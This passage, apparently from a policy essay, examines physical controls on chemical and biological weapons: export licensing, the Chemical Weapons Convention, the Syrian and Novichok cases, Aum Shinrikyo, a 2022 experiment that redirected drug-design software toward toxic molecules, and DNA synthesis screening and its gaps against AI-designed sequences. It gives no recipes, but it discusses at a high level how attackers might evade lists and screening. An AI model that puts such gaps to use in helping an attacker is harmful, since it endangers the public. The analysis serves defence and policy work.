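A country without much chemical industry has to buy precursors abroad, and other governments can block the sales. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Much of the material and equipment had come from Western companies, most of which had broken no law. The Australia Group first met the following year to tighten export controls, and it now includes 42 countries and the European Union.

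The group has no treaty. Its members agree on common lists of precursors, chemical plant equipment and biological materials, and each then requires export licences under its own law. If one member refuses a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before making the same sale. Exporters must also seek a licence for an unlisted chemical when they know, or their government tells them, that the buyer may want it for weapons. Because this rule depends on the buyer's purpose, it leaves much to the judgement of exporters' sales staff.

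Iran and some other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention call the Australia Group discriminatory, because the treaty promises them free trade in chemicals for peaceful use. They have a point about the group's rule-making, which is one-sided in the same way as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's.

How well export licensing works depends on whether anyone checks shipments. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of a precursor in the 1980s. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of shipping chemicals to Syria without licences. Those shipments had gone on for more than two years, even though Syria was one of the most closely watched countries at the time.

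### Declared stockpiles and Syria

The Convention's clearest success is the destruction of old weapons, which has no nuclear equivalent. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American, and OPCW inspectors checked the destruction throughout. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared munition in the world in July 2023, at a depot in Kentucky.

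Inspectors could check only what governments had declared. In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and by some counts more than 1,400. Under threat of American air strikes, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation had shipped out of Syria by June 2014. The declaration was incomplete. A joint UN and OPCW investigation found the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and for several chlorine attacks.

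In November 2017 Russia ended the joint investigation with its Security Council veto, the same obstacle that had worried Baruch. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was about the strongest step they could take on their own, but this did not open the hidden sites.

Those sites opened only after Assad fell in December 2024. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored the country's vote in July, citing a significant change in circumstances. The Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the new government's cooperation in destroying what was left. Funding may now be a bigger obstacle than access. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security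 Is National Security*, warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### The Novichok poisonings

Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of the nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

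No Novichok agent was on the schedules at the time of the 2018 Salisbury attack, although a Russian chemist had revealed the family's existence in the early 1990s. The attack was still plainly illegal, because the general purpose criterion already made any such agent a chemical weapon. Western governments had avoided raising the subject at the OPCW, partly because they did not want to advertise it, since anyone reading the treaty can infer that a newly listed agent works.

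In November 2019 the members agreed to add Novichoks and another group of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the first additions since the treaty began more than a quarter of a century earlier. The OPCW's edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives 7 June 2020 as the effective date. Ten weeks later, in August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. OPCW laboratories found that he had been poisoned with a nerve agent that closely resembled the newly listed ones but was not itself on the list.

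### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo attacked before the Convention was in force, so its history shows what an organised group could do when there were few controls. The sect killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least thirteen in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, and injured thousands more.

The sect could get the materials and published science it needed. It was rich, had trained chemists among its members, and bought supplies through companies it controlled. It had more trouble with production. The factory it built to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly. The sarin used in the subway came from a small, impure batch that its chemists made in a hurry because the leaders expected a police raid, and the attackers spread it crudely. With a working plant and a better means of dispersal, the sect would probably have killed far more people.

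This fits Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about organisations better than a simple explanation based on missing skill. A few chemists could make the agent, but the sect could not run an industrial project under a leader who kept changing his plans.

The case also bears on premise 4. By late 1994 the Japanese police had found residue from sarin in soil near the sect's compound, and a newspaper reported the find on 1 January 1995, eleven weeks before the attack. But Japan had no law against making sarin, and the police were wary of confronting a registered religion. They planned their raids for 22 March, two days after the attack. Japan outlawed sarin the following month. Had the law existed a year earlier, the residue alone would have been evidence of a crime, just as the board wanted the existence of an illegal mine to be evidence of a violation.

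### Controls, norms and low military value

Very few governments have used chemical weapons since 1945, but this is poor evidence that controls on materials work, because the restraint began before the controls did. Germany made thousands of tonnes of nerve agent during the Second World War and never used it in battle. No treaty or licensing system stopped Germany from making it, but German leaders feared retaliation in kind, and soldiers on all sides had gas masks.

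Armies have also found better weapons. Gas drifts with the wind, hinders the troops who follow it, and harms civilians much more than enemy soldiers in protective suits. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) describes a general view that chemical weapons have little military utility, yet counts thousands of deaths from them since 1993. Both can be true because the victims of chemical weapons have mostly been people without protection. Iraq used gas on poorly equipped Iranian soldiers and on Kurdish villagers, and Assad used it on towns he could not easily retake.

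The controls therefore required most governments to give up something they hardly wanted. Verification still helped, because each of the two large possessors could see the other destroying its stocks, but both also had reasons to get rid of old and leaking munitions.

The controls probably had more effect in the few countries that wanted the weapons. Most of the attacks that investigators documented in Syria after 2014 used chlorine, which is much less lethal than sarin, most likely because the government had lost most of its sarin programme and could not easily rebuild it, but could always buy chlorine. Removing the 1,300 tonnes therefore seems to have saved lives without ending the attacks. Iraq could buy precursors more easily in the early 1980s, before the Australia Group existed, but later had to look for less careful suppliers and try to make more of its own. Nuclear controls have a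 similar record.

### The 2022 drug-design experiment

Discussions of AI and chemical weapons usually begin with an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that looks for treatments for rare diseases. Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on how new science affects the weapons treaties, invited the company to talk about misuse. For the talk, its scientists took their software for proposing new drug molecules, which normally avoids toxic ones, and had it look for toxic ones instead.

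Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the program, running on a 2015 Mac, proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours. They included VX and other known agents, although nobody had given the software the structure of VX. Many of the rest were new, and the program predicted that some would be more toxic than VX. The company made none of the molecules and did not examine whether anyone could.

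The company's scientists published a short account in March 2022 to warn their field, leaving out the details that would help someone repeat the work. Reviewers and the editor cut more, according to the chief executive's slides for a later talk (Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*). He and his colleagues wanted developers to control access to such software, train chemists and programmers to think about misuse, and keep a person in charge of what it produces. He briefed the White House and the Australia Group in 2022, and has since asked whether the experiment should have happened.

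Critics mostly accepted the result but disputed its importance. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has more than enough chemical agents. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), who work for the Swiss laboratory that helps run the conference, made a similar point more carefully in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. They argued that known agents are easier to make than new ones because somebody has already worked out how, and that a new agent would still legally be a chemical weapon.

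The predictions also deserve some doubt. At an OPCW workshop in June 2022, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023), the MIT chemist Connor Coley said that the concern was obvious but "should not be overblown". A model's estimate of toxicity is only as reliable as its data, and the new molecules were unlike most of those it had been trained on. Coley added that software for planning syntheses worked well on typical drugs but much less well on nerve agents. His assessment is now four years old, and the software may have improved since.

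*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of AI in cancer research, seems to describe the result accurately. The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but it left open whether any of the new molecules is dangerous. Greater toxicity may be of little use to an attacker anyway. *Drugs as Chemical Weapons* (2023) judges that development peaked with the older nerve agents and that the Novichoks brought no apparent progress. An attacker would more plausibly want a new molecule because it is not on any list of controlled chemicals.

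### The OPCW's work on AI

In October 2024 the OPCW held its first global conference on AI, in Morocco, and in January 2025 it set up a working group of fifteen experts. The group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), says that chemical weapons have been hard to make because making them takes the know-how to troubleshoot and scale up production, and access to precursors, equipment and suppliers. AI tools already help with the know-how by suggesting how to make a molecule and under what conditions.

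The group was more concerned about automation than the critics of 2022 were. Cloud laboratories let a customer design an experiment on a website, and robots then carry it out at the company's site. The customer handles no chemicals and buys no equipment, so a government that monitors purchases would see only part of the activity. The OPCW report cites an earlier RAND study that found fifteen organisations offering such services.

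The small number of companies also makes control more practical, since fifteen companies are far easier to supervise than every buyer of glassware. A cloud laboratory has to possess the ingredients and carry out the reaction, so its owner can find out what a customer is making and refuse. If the industry stays concentrated, it could become a modest chokepoint for people who lack laboratory skills, though it would do nothing about those who have their own laboratory.

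The report makes sixteen recommendations. About half concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations, identify chemicals and train inspectors. Others are that the OPCW keep a list of companies that offer synthesis-planning software, with special attention to those that do not check their users, and draw up signs of misuse for national authorities to look for. The organisation has no mandate to regulate AI, and none of the recommendations would change the schedules or the thresholds. That is understandable for a technical group, but it leaves the hardest question, whether to change them, to governments, which did not add anything to the schedules until 2019.

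### Can a list keep up?

Software can propose thousands of molecules in an afternoon, faster than regulators can add them to a list of named chemicals. The OPCW group estimates that thousands of relatives of the known agents may be similarly lethal and lie outside current controls. This hardly affects the ban, because the general purpose criterion covers even chemicals that nobody has thought of yet. But customs officers, suppliers and inspectors may miss unlisted chemicals, since they cannot judge the purpose of every shipment and work from lists instead.

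Governments can make lists harder to evade. Several entries in Schedule 1 already cover whole families of chemicals instead of single ones. The OPCW's experts also want the organisation to use AI to map the chemistry around known agents, including precursors that the schedules omit, before somebody else does. A supplier could go further by using software to flag any order for a molecule that looks dangerous, whether or not it is listed.

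Such a filter would raise many false alarms. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals already had the right software because some drugs for Alzheimer's disease act on the same target in the body as VX. A filter that blocked everything resembling a nerve agent would therefore also block much medical research. Making exceptions for researchers would require judging a user's purpose, which AI developers also find difficult. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) considers acting earlier, by withholding some of the data used to train predictive models. This has the same weakness as withholding data in biology, because so much toxicity data is already public.

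### Production and quantity

How far quantity still constrains an attacker depends on the attacker's aim. A state that wants to fight a war with gas needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes, along with a factory, shells and trained troops. The Convention's thresholds suit that case well. Thirty tonnes a year is a small output for a chemical company but thousands of times what Aum released in Tokyo.

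At the other extreme, the attackers in the Salisbury assassination attempt needed so little nerve agent that no threshold could have caught its production. For such attacks, governments have to rely on identifying the poison afterwards and punishing whoever sent it. AI makes little difference here, because the states that have poisoned exiles and opponents already employed skilled chemists.

AI could give the most help to small groups that want to kill many people. They need larger quantities of chemicals than a laboratory sample but far less than any plant has to report, so the treaty's inspectors are unlikely to find them. Export licences do not cover domestic purchases, so stopping these groups depends on national rules on the sale of dangerous chemicals and on suppliers who notice an odd order. A model that could diagnose a failed reaction might have helped Aum's chemists with their factory,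 though nobody has measured by how much.

Even with good advice, such a group would have to buy the ingredients, handle them without poisoning itself, make a large enough batch and spread it effectively. Each step gives neighbours, suppliers or the police something to notice, as the soil near Aum's compound did. A chemical agent also does not multiply after release, so poisoning twice as many people requires making and spreading roughly twice as much of it.

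## Biological weapons and the search for a material to control

Unlike a chemical agent, a disease organism multiplies in a laboratory and, if it is contagious, in its victims. Many dangerous organisms also occur in nature. Because someone with a trace of bacteria can grow as much as time and equipment allow, small amounts matter, and the accounting by weight that nuclear inspectors rely on does not work.

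Biology might still have some other chokepoint. To serve the purpose uranium served in the 1946 plan, it would have to be indispensable, scarce, hard to copy and rarely used for lawful purposes. Governments and researchers have looked mainly at stocks of dangerous organisms, laboratory equipment, and synthetic DNA and RNA.

| Candidate | Indispensable? | Scarce? | Hard to copy? | Rare in lawful use? |
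|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly, in weapons-usable form |
| Pathogen stocks | Less than before | Rarely, with smallpox the main exception | No | A few of them |
| Laboratory equipment | As a whole, but hardly any single item | No | Some of it | No |
| Synthetic DNA and RNA | For most engineered organisms, but not for natural ones | Partly, because few firms make long pieces | Hard to make, easy to copy afterwards | No, though dangerous sequences are |

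### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It forbids states to develop, make or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The ban depends on purpose, much like that of the later Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty has no inspectors, factory declarations or schedules of controlled substances.

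The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax does infect livestock in that region, so foreign experts could not dismiss the explanation, and some found it plausible. Investigators were able to map the victims only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they found that the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory. Because even an outbreak next to a weapons plant had an innocent explanation, it did not provide the clear warning, or "red light", that the 1946 board wanted.

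Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing companies' secrets. Longterm Wiki, summarising an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes renewed interest in verification since the treaty's 2022 review conference, partly because AI and better disease surveillance might make it more practical. These are still only ideas, and the treaty has no verification system.

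### Pathogen stocks

Smallpox is the pathogen most like plutonium, because it no longer circulates and only two laboratories, in Atlanta and in Siberia, officially hold the virus. If every dangerous organism were like this, guarding stocks would work about as well as guarding fissile material. Yet even some smallpox stocks have gone unrecorded. In 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found vials of the virus that had been there since the 1950s.

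Most other pathogens are in hospitals, veterinary laboratories, infected animals or soil. Laboratories need them to diagnose disease and develop vaccines, so no government could ban everyone from holding them. The United States instead lists the most dangerous under its Federal Select Agent Program. Laboratories that hold them must register, and the government vets their staff. The Congressional Research Service found that, beyond this programme, no single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity (Legis1, 2026).

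Vetting also cannot guarantee how a trusted person will behave. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked with anthrax lawfully. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked inside the system that guards the stocks, and no inventory by weight would have revealed what was missing.

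Synthetic biology has weakened this control further. Until 2002, anyone who wanted a virus had to get it from nature or from someone who had it. That year, scientists made poliovirus from its published sequence, without a natural sample. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, treat that experiment as the start of the effort to police DNA orders. Guarding stocks no longer guarantees that a virus stays scarce, but it is still worthwhile because having a live organism saves a great deal of difficult work.

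### Laboratory equipment

Equipment is hard to control mainly because it has lawful uses. According to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*, a summary of a proposed EU law, biotechnology accounts for more than 900,000 jobs in the EU, three-quarters of them in health. The incubators and fermenters these people use would also serve a weapons programme. A well-equipped laboratory is therefore almost no evidence that its owner is making a weapon, just as a lawful uranium mine was almost no evidence of a bomb programme.

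Premise 3 held up badly in Iraq, even though inspectors had wide powers. The UN inspectors who quickly uncovered the country's enrichment programme after the 1991 war also visited Al Hakam, its main biological weapons factory, which Iraq said made animal feed. They did not get Iraq to admit the plant's real purpose until 1995. Their best clue was a material, as the Acheson–Lilienthal board might have hoped. Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories cultivate bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. That clue worked because Iraq was producing on a military scale and buying from abroad. It would not help with a small group, because growth medium can be made at home, as hobbyists already do.

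Small laboratories are even easier to miss. In December 2022 a code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into an apparently empty warehouse. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory with mice and containers labelled as infectious. Federal prosecutors charged the operator the following year over the medical test kits he was selling, not over weapons. Nobody had been looking for the laboratory, and finding it was not enough to establish its purpose.

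Export controls may slow a government that has to import larger fermenters and similar machines, which are on the Australia Group's lists. But Macartney, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, points out that controls on dual-use goods came to concentrate on nuclear weapons, while a biological programme can divert accessible civilian equipment. Equipment controls probably have some effect on states and very little on individuals, who do not need to import machinery on that scale.

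### Why synthetic DNA comes closest

DNA carries the instructions for building an organism, and some viruses use the related molecule RNA instead. A scientist who wants a particular stretch of either can send its sequence to a company as a computer file and receive the physical molecule by post. Wormuth, a former US Secretary of the Army who now heads NTI, describes this as the point at which "digital ideas become physical reality". At that point, someone other than the customer can also review the request and refuse it.

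*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) makes the fullest case for controlling synthetic DNA. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a funding organisation, wrote the strategy for IFP, a Washington think tank. They and several research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. They argue that almost every way of engineering an organism that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, whereas restricting a specialised tool may affect only one kind of threat.

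Gene-length DNA is also hard to make well. IFP counts about 200 companies that sell it, a quarter in the United States, a third in China and 11 per cent in the EU. A few governments could therefore regulate most of the suppliers, and in this respect the trade looks more like uranium enrichment than the sale of glassware.

The sequence in a DNA order can also show whether a customer wants part of a smallpox genome or the gene for a fluorescent protein. An inspector who tests a shipment of uranium can learn how much there is and how enriched it is, but not what it will become. Most synthetic DNA is harmless, so a supplier can examine the dangerous fraction and leave the rest alone.

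Synthetic DNA is unlike fissile material in other respects. Anyone with ordinary laboratory skills can copy a piece of DNA, so controlling the supplier does little once the first copy has left the building. An attacker who uses a natural organism may not need synthetic DNA at all. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) puts the lawful market for synthetic DNA at $5.95 billion in 2026, and that market rules out both the activity-based ban and the single world owner of premises 4 and 5. Synthetic DNA is the best candidate in biology for a material to control, but it only partly meets the board's requirements.

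### What the checks can show

In synthesis screening, software compares each requested sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, and the supplier establishes who the customer is. If the software flags an order, staff assess whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence, considering factors such as the person's employer, publications and any sanctions.

Both checks are necessary because it is hard to judge a customer's intent from a dangerous sequence alone. The people most likely to order part of a deadly virus are working on vaccines and treatments. American public health scientists, for example, built a synthetic version of Ebola to test whether the treatments then in use worked.

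The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, gives suppliers test sets in which they have to sort dangerous sequences from harmless ones. NIST reports that by July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75 per cent of the dangerous sequences and sorted 97.88 per cent of all graded sequences correctly. The graded part of the set contains equal numbers of each kind, so these figures imply that the software wrongly flags about one harmless sequence in a hundred. (Medians do not combine exactly, so this is an approximation.)

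Suppose that one order in a million comes from someone planning an attack (an invented figure). Among a million orders, the software would very probably flag that one, along with about 10,000 innocent ones, so a flagged customer would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being an attacker. If the customer check then cleared 99 per cent of the innocent customers and never cleared an attacker, about 100 innocent customers would remain, and the chance would rise to about one in a hundred. That is low, but enough to justify a telephone call before anything is shipped.

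The real number of false alarms is probably lower, because a test set should contain harder cases than everyday business does. But no customer check is as good as the one in the example, and some attackers would have respectable employers, as Ivins did.

Screening is fairly cheap. Software for checking sequences is free. Checking customers has cost more because it takes staff time, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18 while matching or exceeding human accuracy. By comparison, a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210.

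Refusing an order also avoids the long wait for other governments to act on a warning, because the refusal is itself a response and the supplier can make it without anyone else's vote.

### Who has to screen

Suppliers began screening voluntarily in the late 2000s. Their main association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had 40 members from ten countries by 2025 (Diggans 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*). The American government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screened, but suppliers could qualify by simply declaring that they did.

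On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that arrangement with a stricter one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main provisions. Anyone who spends federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must use screening systems that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

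| Place | Position in late 2026 | Whom it binds | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, phased in until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and, through them, their suppliers | Loss of funding; tests by NIST |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Nobody yet; eventually all who make or sell synthetic DNA and RNA in the EU | Proposed audits, and fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue |
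| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody | None |

The American rule contains a small activity-based ban. A grant-holder who buys from an uncertified supplier has broken the rule whatever the DNA is for, so an auditor can establish the violation from an invoice alone. The rule bans unscreened buying, which few honest people need, but leaves DNA synthesis lawful. This seems a better way to adapt premise 4 to biology than looking for a part of the science to prohibit.

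But the rule applies only to people who receive federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The rule also doesn't cover private individuals or suppliers that sell only to private customers. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole American market, and NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term. Until then, the rule rests on executive policy, which another president could revise.

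In Europe the law is still some way off. The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025, and health ministers held their first policy debate on it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect adoption in 2027. Britain has guidance on screening both sequences and customers in some detail, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. IFP cites an estimate that compulsory screening would save British society £3.50 in pandemic damage for every £1 spent. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack with synthetic DNA, and no such attack is known to have happened.

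### How much of the market

Nobody knows what share of orders suppliers screen. Big Think reports the best public count, a world map by the biosecurity organisation IBBIS. By December 2025, IBBIS had identified 69 companies that definitely screened and 16 that did not. The practices of more than 600 others were unknown.

Roughly 10 per cent of companies screen their orders (69 out of about 700). The share of orders screened is surely higher, because most large suppliers screen, including some of the biggest Chinese firms, although China has no national rule requiring it. The number of companies still matters for security, since an attacker needs only one supplier, even a small one. Zakaria and colleagues also describe a free-rider problem, in which companies that screen bear the cost of a benefit everyone shares, while companies that don't screen can sell more cheaply and quickly.

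American demand can lead foreign suppliers to screen orders even where American law does not apply. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States makes 30 to 40 per cent of world purchases, and think its rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders because foreign suppliers want American customers. In one small case IFP describes, a German supplier adopted a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for American research grants. But the suppliers that most need persuading are those without such customers, and they lack this incentive.

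To estimate how complete screening would have to be, IFP worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande on a model in which an attacker may be deterred, refused, reported to the police or allowed to try again. In the model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent of companies made almost no difference, but the benefit grew quickly above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP therefore aims for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030, with 90 per cent of suppliers correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

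On a simple reading, those targets would stop only 72 per cent of single orders placed at random (0.8 × 0.9). The rest of the benefit has to come from fear of being reported. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. It reduced theft in American cities even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. The analogy is helpful, but car thieves steal for money and have other ways to get it, whereas someone planning mass murder may be harder to deter. The authors also work for an organisation that funds screening, although they are open about the model's dependence on all its parts working together.

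The LoJack argument works only if attackers do not know which suppliers screen. This makes a system of physical control depend a little on secrecy, which the 1946 board would have disliked. The system would need much less secrecy if the law required every supplier to screen.

### Desktop synthesizers

A desktop (or benchtop) synthesizer lets researchers print DNA in their own laboratory instead of waiting for a delivery. It also removes the outside supplier, whose involvement was the reason for choosing synthetic DNA as the point of control.

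The machines could make screening harder, much as gas centrifuges made it harder to inspect enrichment plants, by moving the dangerous step from a few large sites to many small ones. That has not happened yet. IFP says few of the machines are in use, but expects them to spread and to produce longer sequences. It argues that building controls into new machines now will be far easier than adding them to thousands of old ones later.

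The new American policy tries to do this. A machine bought under it must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, and may work offline only within limits that NIST has verified. In effect, this moves the supplier's check into the machine. The EU proposal would also require built-in screening. Nuclear inspectors never had this option, because nobody can build a centrifuge that detects what its owner intends to do with the uranium, whereas a synthesizer can at least detect a dangerous sequence.

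The American rule applies to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about those already in laboratories, according to *Science* reporting quoted in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to. Export controls also cover some synthesizers, and Rossa, in *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, suggests extending checks to the chemicals they use. The idea comes from a short research submission and needs much more work, but it could reach machines already sold, since they still need supplies.

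Monrad, Janika and Tessa wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (November 2026) that, as far as they could tell, no one in the world was working full-time on securing these machines.

### Who keeps up with the evaders

Barnard and colleagues insisted in 1946 that a control agency had to be as inventive as anyone trying to evade it. The people who run screening need to be just as inventive, because their databases describe only threats that somebody has already recognised.

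AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in the screening software that suppliers use. Developers have since repaired it, and the EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary, reports a detection rate of about 97 per cent after the repair. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz 2026) describes a harder test of four repaired tools. Two performed robustly as they were, and the other two improved after upgrades. These are good results for a repair, but the tests used designs that the testers thought of. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, also calls for new approaches to screening.

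The episode resembles what the board had in mind, because researchers on the defending side found and fixed the weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it. But they worked for a software company and its partners, and no law had given them the job. Google DeepMind has also developed a way to watermark AI-designed proteins so that a supplier could recognise where a design came from. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a proof of concept. A watermark can help honest designers identify themselves, but a missing one would be little reason for suspicion until nearly all honest designers used them.

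NIST is the nearest thing to an official controller. Under the November policy it will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screening systems and suppliers by trying to get past them. The board would have approved of this testing but been less happy with the funding, since the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford who welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

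Designs unlike anything in nature will probably be the hardest problem for NIST. Companies now decide case by case how to handle orders for them, according to NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture*. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not be enough once novel organisms become easy to design. Some developers are working on software that predicts what a sequence would do instead of looking for a match, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends that the government invest in screening that adapts. The AI advances that help people evade screening should also help improve it, but somebody has to pay for that work, and customers who want DNA quickly have little reason to.

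The work is therefore split among a government laboratory, AI companies, suppliers, charities and a few university groups. IFP counts fewer than fifty people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. The 1946 board's argument for expertise applies fully to biology, but its argument for ownership does not. NIST can test a DNA company without owning it, but it needs people who understand the newest design tools as well as their makers do.

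### The case for physical controls, and against relying on them

In August 2026 RAND published a roadmap of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* groups them by aim: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attacks. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that the threat calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches".

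The 1946 board also wanted controls at every stage, but RAND gives information a permanent place among them, through tiers of access to the most dangerous biological data. The board could plan to give up secrecy because it could control uranium instead. Biology has no material that is as effective to control. But restricting a few new datasets and making materials harder to get can each make up for some of the other's failures, because an attacker needs both the material (DNA or an organism) and the knowledge to use it.

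However, two of RAND's layers may fail together, because a capable AI system could help the same person with both the biology and the search for a careless supplier. Treating the layers as independent would then overstate the protection.

Lentzos and Stevens, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2026, are more sceptical and find the inherited arms-control and export-control frameworks a poor fit. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which reports on a workshop held alongside the 2025 Paris AI summit, says that norms such as the Biological Weapons Convention predate current AI and are not well suited to the problems it raises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) says that the main safeguards, DNA synthesis rules and export controls, are not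 enforced well enough to keep pace with falling technical barriers.

The record of the older tools supports the sceptics. A treaty between governments did not stop the Soviet programme and does little to restrain private groups, and export licences do not cover domestic sales.

This criticism applies only partly to synthesis screening, because screening covers domestic sales and can examine each order as it arrives. But Gronvall points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the American policy applies only within the United States. Even the strongest advocates have become more cautious. The day after the White House announcement, Monrad and colleagues wrote that, because of technical advances in the previous six months, screening as most suppliers now practise it is not enough by itself. They still think better screening can secure the supply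 of DNA, but acknowledge that it may prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on other physical chokepoints, including live pathogens and contract and automated laboratories.

Critics of heavy reliance on controls usually want more money for defence. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural epidemics. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* makes preparedness the centre of its strategy, on the view that people are less likely to attempt an attack that would achieve little. Preparedness would not deter someone who wants to kill whatever the consequences, but it would reduce how many people they killed.

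The board of 1946 saw no adequate defence against atomic weapons. Vaccines, masks, clean air and treatments can protect people against disease, although the covid-19 vaccines took more than two years to reach many people in poor countries. IFP therefore makes a modest case for screening, arguing that it can buy time while governments build those defences. A control that delays attackers for five or ten years would have disappointed Barnard and colleagues, who wanted a lasting system, but in biology it could help a great deal if governments use the time.
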